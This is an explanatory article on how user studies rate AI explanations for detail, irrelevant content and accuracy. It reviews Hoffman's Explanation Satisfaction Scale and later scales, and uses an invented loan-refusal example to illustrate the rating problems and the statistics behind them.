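# Rating AI explanations for detail, irrelevance and accuracy in user studies

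## What raters are asked about an AI explanation

An AI explanation is text or a display meant to tell a person why an AI system gave an output or took an action. For example, a lender's system may give an applicant the reason it refused a loan, or a robot may explain why it took a particular route. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition is deliberately broad, so even a false or unintelligible account counts as an explanation, and its quality has to be measured separately.

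A common way to measure the quality of an AI explanation is to have raters, who may be study participants, experts or trained annotators, score it on whether it gives enough detail, contains irrelevant material and is accurate. However, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 papers, 0.7% of the explainable-AI literature in its search, validated their explanations with human subjects. Many of the evaluations asked little more than whether the reader found the method explainable, yes or no. A designer can't learn what to fix from a bare "no", but might from scores on separate qualities, provided that raters and researchers mean the same things by them.

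### How a rating study runs

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, ran a typical study. (BDI agents are programs that choose actions from stored beliefs, desires and intentions.) Winikoff recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and described two systems to them, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each system had three scenarios, each giving a situation, what the system did and, for two of the three groups of participants, the system's explanation. After each explanation, participants answered a set of items, which are the individual questions or statements in a questionnaire. They rated the quality items, taken from a questionnaire by the psychologist Hoffman and colleagues, on a five-point scale. For the level of detail, they chose between too little, about right and too much.

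Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one of two attention checks, which asked whether they agreed with a plainly false statement. Another 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust. Winikoff excluded both groups, more than a third of the responses, so the scores describe 104 people who read with some care.

Some studies use rankings instead of scales. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 participants ranked three explanations of the same fact-check from best to worst on each criterion. A ranking shows which explanation is best, but all three could still be bad.

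### A refused loan

An invented case will help to keep the qualities apart. A lender's system refuses a loan because the applicant's debt payments take 48% of income and the lender's limit is 40%. The system used no other reason. The applicant asks why, and receives one of four answers:

- Version A: "We refused your application because your debt payments take 48% of your income. Our limit is 40%."
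- Version B: "We refused your application because of your financial profile."
- Version C: version A, followed by "We received your application on a Tuesday. Our system handles several thousand applications a month." Both sentences are true.
- Version D: "We refused your application because you missed a payment in March. A missed payment is a strong sign that a borrower will struggle with new debt, so our system gives it great weight." The applicant has never missed a payment.

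### Detail, relevance and accuracy as relations

It is tempting to treat the three qualities as properties of the text, like its word count. Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, reject that view even for the word "explanation": whether something explains depends on what the user needs, already knows and wants to do. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, reach a similar place through the philosopher H. P. Grice, who in 1975 set out maxims for cooperative conversation. Speakers should say what they believe to be true, give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, and keep to what is relevant. These maxims correspond closely to ratings of accuracy, detail and irrelevance. (Grice's fourth maxim, on manner, asks for clarity and order.)

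Level of detail is how much information an explanation contains relative to what the reader needs. Merhout and Inclezan showed 12 people the same program-generated explanation of why a nurse had a certain day off. Three wanted more information, eight found the amount right and one found it too much. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of software that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings, six of the eight experts preferred a medium level of detail, two preferred a detailed explanation and none chose "brief".

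Readers' sense of how much detail they need can also change while the explanation stays the same. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested a notice that disclosed what an explanation did not cover. When the explanation listed how much each input had counted towards a result, participants gave it lower ratings for sufficient detail with the notice than without it. The researchers guess that the notice made people aware of what was missing. If so, better-informed readers can give an explanation a lower score for detail than readers who do not know what it leaves out.

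Lending law has had to settle how much detail an explanation needs, and it rejects both too little and too much. US guidance in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit, and adds that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders may write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the person, so "debt payments relative to income" would probably be enough on its own. European law requires more. The Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that people must be able to understand which of their data an automated credit check used and how. Giving them the algorithm is not enough, and according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, neither is a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure. The court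 suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which for the loan means stating how far the debt payments would have to fall.

Irrelevant content is material that does not help answer the question, even if it is true. Relevance therefore depends on the question, and a "why" question usually implies an unspoken "rather than". Winikoff gives the example of an agent that fetches its own staff card in order to get coffee from a kitchen. If asked why it did so, the agent can cite six factors, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine was out of the office. If asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it needs to cite only that it had a card and preferred using its own. The colleague's absence is still true, but it does not help answer this second question. Similarly, the sentence about Tuesday in version C would be a good answer to an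 applicant who had asked when the form arrived.

An explanation can be checked for two kinds of accuracy. Factual accuracy is whether its statements are true of the world, such as whether the applicant missed a payment in March. Faithfulness is whether it describes what actually produced the output. If the system had really refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, version A would be factually accurate but unfaithful. The CFPB guidance requires faithfulness, since the reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered. Phillips and colleagues separate both from the accuracy of the decision, because a system can refuse the wrong person and still explain correctly how it reached that decision.

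Raters may use neither standard. In one item, *XplainLLM* (2023) asks raters whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making, but it describes the resulting scores as a measure of whether explanations align with the evaluator's own knowledge or expectations. That description is sensible, since few raters can inspect a model's workings, but matching a rater's expectations is different from accurately reflecting the model's decision-making.

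### Scoring the four versions

Suppose that a careful rater knows the applicant's records and the lender's rule, and marks three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Reasonable scores would be these:

| Version | "Has enough detail" | "Contains irrelevant content" | "Is accurate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ratio and limit | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B: "financial profile" | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C: A plus useless facts | 5 | 4 | 5 |
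| D: invented missed payment | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Version B easily gets its 5 for accuracy, because a phrase that vague could hardly be false. A US lender could not rely on it, because Regulation B, the federal rule behind the CFPB guidance, requires specific reasons, and citing only internal standards or a failed credit score is not enough. Version C has all the detail of A, plus padding. If the detail item used a scale from too little to too much, though, some raters would mark C as "too much" because of the padding, and the item would then partly measure irrelevance.

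Version D is awkward to rate because its reason is specific and on topic but false. A rater could argue that a false reason is also irrelevant, since it does not help answer the question, but that would count one fault twice. It is cleaner to mark it down only for accuracy. The applicant would spot the error at once, but a paid rater who sees only the text cannot tell D from A and might well prefer D for its fluency.

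Averaging the columns hides most of these differences. Agreement with the irrelevance item signals low quality, so researchers reverse-score it before averaging (on this scale, by subtracting the rating from 6). Version B, the uninformative answer, and version D, the fabricated one, then both average 3.67.

### Goodness, satisfaction and what the user can do

The same statements measure different things depending on who answers them and when. Hoffman and colleagues use "explanation goodness" for a judgement someone makes by reading the explanation, without a task to do, and ticking yes or no on a checklist. They want researchers who did not build the system to make this judgement. Explanation satisfaction is how far users feel they understand the system, and users report it after working with the system and its explanations. The lists of statements for the two measures share much of their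 wording, including an item on sufficient detail.

Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, imagine a scientist who explains quantum computing well to a colleague and then repeats the same words to a child. The child doesn't understand, though the explanation is as good as before. Even so, they argue that researchers rely too much on users' reactions, because each user sees few explanations. In one of their experiments, participants saw 14 decisions in up to two hours, whereas an explanation template (fixed wording that software fills in for each case) can produce thousands of explanations. One explanation from their templates supported a prediction that a person would reoffend with eight similar people, only two of whom had reoffended. Explanations that contradicted the prediction in this way were rare, so a handful of users could easily have missed them. Inspecting the whole set exposes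 them, but it can't show what a particular reader needed to know.

Much rating work falls between the two. Winikoff's participants answered satisfaction items about robots they had only read about, so they could only imagine being users.

Neither kind of judgement measures what people can do after reading an explanation. Phillips and colleagues describe tests in which people predict a system's output, or how it would change with a different input. In the loan example, a researcher could ask whether the 40% limit would still block the application if debt payments fell to 38% of income. A reader of version A can answer, but a reader of version B has to guess, and a reader of version D will look for a missed payment instead.

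*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) measured both satisfaction with an AI agent and performance on a later test without help. The 189 participants practised choosing the age at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third got useful ones, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payments. On the test, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The useful group's error was significantly lower than the empty group's but not significantly lower than that of the group without explanations, though the useful group earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both. Satisfaction with the agent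 was equivalent in the two groups that got explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Two of the three statements behind that score concerned enjoyment, so it is better evidence of whether people liked the agent than of how they would rate detail or accuracy.

### Study designs and basic statistics

Researchers comparing versions of an explanation can show each person one version and compare groups (a between-participant design) or show each person every version (a within-participant design). The within-participant design needs fewer people and reduces the effect of harsh and lenient raters, since each person rates every version. However, version B can look thinner to someone who has just read version A. To avoid this carry-over, *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) gave each group explanations from only one kind of prompt. *From latent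 factors to language* (2025) also used a between-participant design and cites a review in which 55% of studies did so. By contrast, the 33 participants in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) rated six types of explanation for every scenario they answered. Studies commonly mix the two designs. Winikoff, for example, showed each participant one type of explanation across several scenarios.

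The mean, standard deviation and standard error then summarise the scores. If five people rate the detail of version A as 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the mean is 20/5 = 4. The standard deviation measures how far individual scores lie from the mean. Here it is √(6/4), or about 1.22, where 6 is the sum of the squared distances from the mean and 4 is one less than the number of scores. The standard error measures how much the mean would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new samples. For independent scores, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, here 1.22/√5, or about 0.55. With 500 raters who disagreed just as much, the standard deviation would stay near 1.22, but the standard error would fall to about 0.055.

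A standard deviation can describe the spread of something other than opinions. Liedeker and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, report a mean of 23.58 complete sets of ratings per explanation, with a standard deviation of 2.57. That standard deviation measures how evenly they spread their raters over the explanations, not whether the raters agreed. The formula for the standard error also assumes that scores are independent. Six scores from one of Winikoff's participants give less information than six scores from six people, because someone who is generous about the pancake robot will probably be generous about the drone.

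## How the three items entered the standard questionnaire, and why one was dropped

The quality items in Winikoff's robot study come from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which many researchers use to score AI explanations. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) wrote the scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* after reviewing psychological research on explanation and trust, including a study of drivers learning to use cruise control. They identified seven attributes of explanations: understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. They then drafted nine statements from these attributes.

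Three of the nine statements resemble the ratings of detail, irrelevance and accuracy: that the explanation "has sufficient detail", that it "contains irrelevant details", and that it shows how accurate the software is. The other six concern understanding, satisfaction, completeness, knowing how to use the software, usefulness for the reader's goals and knowing when to trust the software. The list of seven attributes doesn't include irrelevance, so it is unclear what in the literature prompted the statement about it.

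### A review by 35 practitioners

Before trying the draft on users, Hoffman and colleagues asked explainable-AI researchers whether its statements were suitable for measuring satisfaction with explanations. They handed it out at a meeting sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and 35 people replied. Fifteen called themselves computer scientists and only three psychologists. Each respondent marked every statement as "essential", "useful but not essential" or "not necessary".

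The usual summary of such judgements is the content validity ratio (CVR), which C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. For each statement,

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of judges and nₑ is the number who chose "essential". The ratio is +1 if every judge chose "essential", 0 if exactly half did and −1 if nobody did.

Hoffman and colleagues used a more lenient variant, which counts "useful" as well as "essential" ratings. Suppose 10 of the 35 had called a statement essential, 18 useful and 7 unnecessary. Lawshe's formula gives (10 − 17.5)/17.5 = −0.43, which would normally rule the statement out. The variant gives (28 − 17.5)/17.5 = +0.60. If people ticked one of the three boxes at random, the average would be −0.33 by Lawshe's method and +0.33 by the variant, because the variant counts two of the three boxes in the statement's favour.

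Their reported averages range from 0.43, for people with doctorates, to 0.60, for computer scientists. They cite a critical value of 0.50 but accept the lower averages because their sample was fairly large. More judges do justify a lower threshold, but Lawshe's thresholds assume that only "essential" counts. An average of 0.43 means that about three in ten judgements were "not necessary", which is not far below the share that random answers would produce. The averages are also for groups of respondents, not single statements, so they don't show how the detail or accuracy item was rated.

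### Why the irrelevance item went

Many of the practitioners found the irrelevance statement confusing, and it was the only one of the nine that needed reverse scoring. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it and recalculated their results. They do not report how many practitioners complained or what confused them.

The reviewing task may have contributed to the complaints. Without an explanation to rate, the practitioners had to decide whether "contains irrelevant details" was essential for measuring satisfaction, which is an easy question to find confusing because a satisfying explanation lacks such details. A user who has just read version C of the loan explanation, with its sentence about Tuesday, has a simpler task. The complaints are therefore weak evidence that users would misread the item, although some raters may still answer a reverse-scored item the wrong way round.

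The reasons for dropping the irrelevance item are not evidence that irrelevant content doesn't matter to users. A positive wording, such as "contains only relevant details", would have removed the need for reverse scoring and kept relevance in the questionnaire. Without such an item, padding does not directly lower an explanation's score. Version C could score as well as version A on every remaining item, and might score higher on the one about completeness.

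### What the accuracy item measures

The accuracy item stayed in the questionnaire. In its 2018 wording, raters judge whether the explanation "shows me how accurate" the software is, not whether the explanation itself is true. Version A of the loan explanation truthfully gives the system's reason, but a careful rater should disagree with the item because the explanation contains nothing about how often the lender's system gets decisions right. If version D, which invents a missed payment, also falsely claimed "Our system is right 99% of the time," a rater who believed that claim would agree strongly.

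The accuracy item was deliberately worded to be about the software. The draft had the same meaning, and so does the matching item in the goodness checklist, which is about how "accurate or reliable" the software is. Yet the accuracy of explanations did matter in the literature behind the checklist. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page on the website of an explainable-AI toolkit, describes good explanations as "veridical or accurate with respect to the thing being explained", with "an appropriate amount of detail and a clear focus". The items cover little of this. "Sufficient detail" covers too little detail but not too much, no item covers focus, and accuracy refers to the software rather than the explanation.

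It is defensible for a satisfaction scale not to ask whether an explanation is true, because few users can check that, while they can report whether they learned how reliable the system is. But researchers can misinterpret the item about reliability if they rely on its one-word label.

### Cronbach's alpha

Hoffman and colleagues also report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to a set of items rise and fall together. Its formula is

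α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ²/s²)

where k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i (the standard deviation squared) and s² is the variance of people's total scores. Take eight items that each have a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, the totals have a variance of 8 and alpha is 0. If the answers move in perfect step, the totals have a variance of 64 and alpha is 1. A variance of 32 gives 8/7 × (1 − 8/32) = 0.86, the value that they report. Researchers commonly treat anything above 0.7 as acceptable.

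They put the average correlation between pairs of items at 0.71, which does not fit. For items with equal variances, alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Eight items with an average correlation of 0.71 give a standardised alpha of 5.68/5.97, or about 0.95. Unequal variances can make the ordinary alpha differ from the standardised one, but seldom by as much as the gap between 0.95 and 0.86. An alpha of 0.86 needs an average correlation of only about 0.43. The reported correlations between single items and the total range from 0.41 to 0.76, but they would average more than 0.8 if the average correlation between items were 0.71. The 0.71 is therefore probably wrong, and the 0.86 may well be right.

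It is less clear whose answers the 0.86 describes. It appears straight after the practitioners' review and before any test in which people rated explanations. If it comes from the practitioners' judgements, it shows that those who thought one statement essential tended to think the others essential too. It would not show whether users' satisfaction ratings are consistent across the statements.

### The test with eight volunteers

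The researchers then tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions, although the analysis includes only two of these topics. A few experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers running the test wrote the bad ones. The good explanation of phone directions begins with satellites fixing the phone's position, while the bad one begins by crediting the phone's "really accurate maps".

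Good explanations received a mean total of 42.75 (SD 3.40), and bad ones 30.00 (SD 11.46). The first mean is impossible for the scale as described, since eight items scored from 1 to 5 cannot total more than 40. The volunteers may have answered the original draft, since nine items could total 45, or the answer scale may have had more than five points.

The significance test has a misprint too. Hoffman and colleagues compare the two sets of ratings with an F statistic, which sets the difference between groups against the variation within them, and print F(1,6) = 0.455 with p < .08. An F of 0.455 would give a p-value of about 0.53, so a difference this large would turn up about half the time by chance alone. An F of 4.55 gives 0.077, as claimed. The other figures confirm that the decimal point slipped. If four volunteers rated the good explanations and four the bad ones, then

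F = (42.75 − 30.00)² / ((3.40² + 11.46²)/4) = 162.56/35.72 = 4.55

The corrected result is a large difference between two groups of four people, but it misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Hoffman and colleagues call it only marginally significant, but conclude from it and the practitioners' review that the scale "is valid".

A larger sample would not have fixed the design, because the bad explanations combined all three faults. The paper describes them as sparse, with irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. Volunteers who noticed only the sparseness could have produced the whole drop in the total, so the test cannot show that the detail item responds to detail or that the accuracy item responds to accuracy. Testing each item separately requires explanations with one fault each, like the vague, padded and false versions of the loan explanation. The materials also described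 how a technology works in general, not why it produced a particular output, which is what the refused applicant wants to know.

### Seven items, and some mistaken readings

*Measures for explainable AI*, the 2023 journal version, has seven items. It omits the item about judging when to trust the software, although trustworthiness is still in its list of attributes. It also leaves out the figures from the practitioners and volunteers, which are the evidence for the scale. A study that reports using "the Hoffman scale" may have used either version. The maximum total is 40 with eight items and 35 with seven.

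Researchers also adapt the items freely. Shymanski and colleagues cite the review of the nine statements as the precedent for their own list, which focuses more narrowly on the feeling of satisfaction. Any support the practitioners gave the original statements does not carry over to different ones.

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave the eight items to ten novices and ten experts in machine learning. Participants had used charts to explore how a trained model made its predictions. The median answer was 5 out of 5 on the accuracy item and 4 on the detail item, and alpha was 0.74. According to the abstract, novices rated the explanations as "useful, accurate, and trustworthy". But the accuracy item was that the explanations "show me how accurate it is", where "it" is the trained model, so the high score means that participants felt they had learned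 how well the model performs. No item covered whether the charts described the model correctly.

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) used a German translation of the questionnaire with 196 participants, who judged models that recognise handwritten digits. One group rated an "explanation" that consisted of two percentages, the model's accuracy on two sets of data. The other group also saw a picture of where the model was uncertain, and rated that. Participants in the first group could fully agree with the accuracy item even though the percentages didn't explain any individual prediction. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and alpha was 0.746. The translation also changed the last item from judging when to trust the system to knowing how trustworthy it is.

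A third study, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), had 15 people play a loan-approval game with one of three kinds of explanation or none. Its appendix prints the seven items of 2023 word for word but wrongly credits them to the "COP-12 framework" by Nauta and others, so a reader looking for their validation would search the wrong literature. It also describes the items as covering correctness, among other things, though none of them is about whether an explanation is correct. The scoring is unclear, because the main text gives a five-point scale and the appendix a seven-point one. The study also reports a mean score of 2.81 for the group that received no explanation, although most of the statements begin with "This explanation".

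Both alphas, 0.74 and 0.746, come from people who rated explanations, so they are better evidence of internal consistency than the original 0.86. They are lower but still acceptable. Because they apply to the whole set of items, neither supports using the detail item or the accuracy item alone.

### Three other scales

One of several newer alternatives is the System Causability Scale, which Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) introduced in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, particularly for use in medicine. It has ten items and is modelled on a well-known usability questionnaire. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* prints an adapted version, whose first item is that the data "included all relevant known causal factors with sufficient precision and granularity". A rater who disagrees may have missed a factor or wanted finer detail, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.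 Another item measures whether users can change the level of detail on demand, so a fixed explanation would fail it even if it were exactly the right length. In the *Moral Decision Making* study, the researchers used the answers to prompt follow-up questions in interviews with experts, which is sensible because the interviewer can ask what a low score meant.

The System Causability Scale was reviewed a second time when it was translated. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) asked 15 experts which items were necessary and scored the answers with Lawshe's original formula, requiring a minimum of 0.49. They removed the item about most people learning to understand the explanations quickly, which scored 0.08. They kept the item about understanding causality, the quality the scale is named for, with a published score of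 0.55. That score is impossible with 15 experts, since 11 votes for "necessary" give 0.47, which would have failed the item, and 12 give 0.60.

The most direct successor to Hoffman's scale is the XEQ (XAI Experience Quality) scale. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues designed it for whole exchanges in which a user receives several explanations (*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, 2024). They pooled items from Hoffman's scales and the System Causability Scale, added their own and cut the list to 32. Thirteen experts then rated each item's relevance, leaving 18 items.

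In that review, ten of the 13 experts thought the item on sufficient detail was relevant. That proportion, 0.77, was just under the conventional minimum of 0.78, but the researchers kept the item for further testing. Another candidate item, that all parts of the experience were "suitable and necessary", resembled a positively worded irrelevance item. It fell below the researchers' cut-off, so at most nine experts can have thought it relevant. Its failure suggests that reverse scoring was not the only obstacle to measuring irrelevance, though the item also combined two questions. The candidate item on accuracy was that the experience showed "how accurate the system is". The closest item in the final scale is that the information showed that the system "performs well". If an explanation reveals that a system often makes mistakes, users should agree with the first item and disagree with the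 second.

Wijekoon and colleagues tested the 18 items on 238 people, far more than Hoffman's eight. Participants watched either a good exchange or a deliberately poor one, with a chatbot that recommends university courses or a website for welfare applications. Out of a possible 90, the good exchanges averaged 70.96 and the poor ones 57.97, a significant difference. Alpha was 0.956. When 35 students answered again four weeks later, their two totals correlated at 0.76, a check that Hoffman's scale lacked. But the poor exchanges had several faults at once, including too little variety and explanations that did not suit the user's purpose or knowledge, so the result still supports the total score more than any single item.

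In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) tested their statements the most thoroughly of all, but the statements are about a system's inputs, such as an applicant's debt or credit score. One form has eight items for numerical inputs, and another has nine for categorical inputs. After expert interviews, two focus groups and a pilot study, 1,440 people each rated three inputs. The researchers used half of the sample to find which items people answered alike and the other half to check the grouping. Both halves supported two groups of items, one on knowing what an input means and how it is measured, and one on whether it belongs in the prediction. A model with a single group fitted much worse. The researchers measured reliability with McDonald's omega, which is related to alpha but allows some items to reflect the underlying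 quality more strongly than others. Values in the second half ranged from 0.84 to 0.92.

That evidence is much stronger than the evidence for Hoffman's scale, but it addresses an earlier question. An applicant may understand what a missed payment is and agree that lenders should consider it, yet still receive version D. The table compares what each scale covers and who took part in its testing.

| Scale | Detail | Irrelevant content | Accuracy | People in the tests |
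|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale (2018) | Sufficient detail | Dropped | Shows how accurate the software is | 35 practitioners, 8 volunteers |
| System Causability Scale | Precision of causal factors; control over detail | None | No inconsistencies between explanations | A small medical pilot, according to Wijekoon and colleagues; 15 experts and 5 students for the Italian version |
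| XEQ scale | Sufficient detail | Candidate item rejected | Shows that the system performs well; explanations are consistent | 13 experts, 238 participants |
| Feature Understandability Scale | None | Whether an input matters to the outcome | None | 6 experts, 5 people in focus groups, 89 in a pilot, 1,440 participants |

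## Rating the level of detail

Every revision of Hoffman's scale has kept the item on sufficient detail, and later studies continue to use it. In *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), for example, people who had looked at explanations of an image classifier rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that the explanations "have sufficient detail". Raters can use this item to report too little detail but not too much, which is why the padded version C of the loan explanation got the same 5 as version A.

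The alternative is a two-sided scale that runs from "too little" through "about right" to "too much", like the one Winikoff used for the robots. The middle rating is the best because both ends indicate a fault. Food researchers use this format to find out whether a soft drink is too sweet or not sweet enough.

Research on leadership has compared the two formats directly. In *The Too Little / Too Much Scale*, Vergauwe, Wille and colleagues (2017) had raters score leaders' behaviour on both an ordinary five-point scale and a scale from −4 (much too little) to +4 (much too much). With the ordinary scores, the relationship between behaviour and performance looked like a straight line. With the two-sided scores it was an inverted U, with the best performance between the extremes. The ordinary scores separated degrees of "too little" but not degrees of "too much". A nine-point version of the ordinary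 scale did no better, so the number of points did not explain the difference. Raters of explanations who get an ordinary scale have the same difficulty in recording excess.

In *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small devices, 30 participants complained that too much text made the explanations hard to read. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which larger explanations slowed 100 participants down and left them less satisfied.

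A third format puts both extremes of the two-sided scale at the bottom. *KnowSim* (2026), a study of how well AI assistants adapt to what a user knows, includes a nine-point item on whether the explanations fitted the user's level, with "way too basic" and "way too advanced" both at the low end. Higher scores are always better, so they are safer to average, but a designer can't tell from a low score whether to add material or cut it. *KnowSim* partly addresses this with a separate item on whether the assistant gave too much information at once.

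The two-sided scale has a weakness too, because raters can easily choose the best answer, "about right", without thinking. *Consumers with high frequency of 'just about right' in JAR scales* (2021) presents evidence from food research that people who often choose the middle answer may be making less effort. A large share of "about right" answers is stronger evidence that the level of detail suits raters if the same raters marked a deliberately under-detailed explanation as "too little".

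### Why the average misleads

Suppose a lender tests three refusal letters, each on 20 applicants, and codes "too little" as −1, "about right" as 0 and "too much" as +1.

| Letter | Too little | About right | Too much | Mean | Mean distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 8 | 12 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Judged by the mean, the second letter is as good as the first, and the third is the worst. Yet nobody thought that the second letter had the right amount of detail, while 12 of 20 applicants thought that the third did. The mean distance from the midpoint, which ignores the sign of each answer, puts the letters in a sensible order. If L is the share of raters who answer "too little" and M the share who answer "too much", then on this three-point scale

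mean = M − L

mean distance = M + L

Complaints of too much detail and too little detail cancel out in the mean rating, but both increase the distance from the rating for the right amount of detail. On a five-point scale, this distance also reflects how far from right each rater found the explanation.

The distance doesn't show whether an explanation has too little detail or too much, so a study should also give the share of raters in each category. For the 12 people who read Merhout and Inclezan's explanation of a nurse's day off, the mean is −0.17 and the mean distance 0.33. The shares are more useful to a designer because they show that three of the four complaints were about too little detail. A designer who looked only at the second letter's mean would leave that letter unchanged, but the even split among its raters would call for a different remedy, perhaps a short letter with a longer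 one on request.

### Complexity ratings over 30 scenarios

Signed scores can also mislead researchers who use them to predict satisfaction. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to be different for the outcome to change. One told a 31-year-old woman with a high school education that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn above average. To vary complexity, the researchers wrote explanations of different lengths and with different numbers of recommendations for similar problems. They recruited 206 people through Prolific and excluded ten whose answers looked careless. The remaining 196 each rated all 30 explanations, giving 5,880 sets of ratings.

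Participants rated satisfaction and six other qualities from 1 to 6, but complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex). The complexity scale accompanied the statement that the explanation "has an appropriate level of detail and complexity". A participant who strongly agreed, and was used to the highest number being the best, could easily have marked +2 by mistake. The item also treats detail and complexity as one quality.

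The average complexity score for a scenario ranged from −1.03 to 0.84, and the mean of these averages was −0.26, slightly on the simple side. Their standard deviation, 0.39, measures how much the averages differed between scenarios, not whether raters agreed about any one scenario. An average near 0 could mean that raters agreed or that they were split. A split is quite possible, because Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* that some participants rated nearly every scenario as highly complex while others rated them as simpler.

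In the 2025 paper, Domnich and colleagues used the same ratings to study what makes an explanation satisfying. When they grouped the ratings by satisfaction, high satisfaction tended to go with complexity scores near 0 and low satisfaction was more common at both extremes, as one would expect from a two-sided scale. But they entered the signed score into a linear regression, which predicts satisfaction from a weighted sum of the other ratings. Complexity received a weight of only 0.08, compared with 0.36 each for feasibility and trust. They concluded that complexity "appears independent" and that more detail need not reduce satisfaction.

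A straight line can't describe a relationship that rises and then falls. Suppose satisfaction is 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 when complexity is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Complexity determines satisfaction completely, yet the correlation between them is zero. Replacing each complexity score with its distance from 0 changes the correlation to −1.

The correction might be small in the real data. The researchers also tried a random forest, which can fit curved relationships, and it explained about 74% of the variance in satisfaction, the same as the linear model. So complexity probably adds little to a prediction that already uses the other six ratings. It could still be related to satisfaction, since a rater who found an explanation too simple may also have marked it down for completeness. The ratings are public, so anyone could check by rerunning the regression with the distance from 0.

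### Detail, length, completeness and complexity

Length is the easiest of these to separate from detail. Version A of the loan explanation has 17 words and version C has 32, but C tells the applicant nothing more about the refusal. Raters may still take length as a sign of detail. In *When More Words Say Less* (2026), a study of image descriptions, the researchers warned participants that a long description might contain less information than a short one, because earlier work had found that raters use length as a shortcut. Raters of AI explanations could get the same warning. (Length can also affect whether people believe an explanation, which is a matter for ratings of accuracy.)

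Completeness is the share of the system's reasons that the explanation includes. Version A is complete because the system had no other reason. If the system had also used a recent change of address, version A would be incomplete, though just as specific about debt. The phrase "financial profile" in version B is so vague that it could cover both reasons without identifying either.

Complexity concerns how many parts an explanation has and how they fit together. The lender could add to version A, "Even if your income rose by a tenth, your debt payments would still exceed our limit." That is true, but the applicant has to follow a hypothetical case in which the decision stays the same.

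*Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured complexity by counting causes. The researchers showed people pairs of explanations for predictions about weather or illegal activity at sea, one fuller than the other, and analysed the answers of 111 participants. People generally gave the fuller explanation higher ratings, including for sufficient detail. But the fullest version, which spelled out every logical step, did not score significantly differently from one without the redundant steps. About 65% of the participants who compared these two said that the fullest version added no helpful information, and many called it repetitive in their comments. The ratings alone would not have revealed this padding, which the researchers discovered because they had also asked an open question.

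In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues varied the complexity of explanations in two ways in an early 2024 study of credit risk. Each explanation used one to three features (facts about the applicant or the loan) and took the form of a plain reason, a counterfactual or a more complicated "even if" statement. Each of the 280 participants saw eight explanations of a single form and answered questions on a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not".

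About 35% of answers rated the detail as sufficient when the explanation had one feature, 50% when it had two and 60% when it had three. Understandability ratings peaked at two features and were slightly lower for three. The detail score might have kept rising with a fourth feature. One would expect a rising score from an item that doesn't measure whether there is too much detail.

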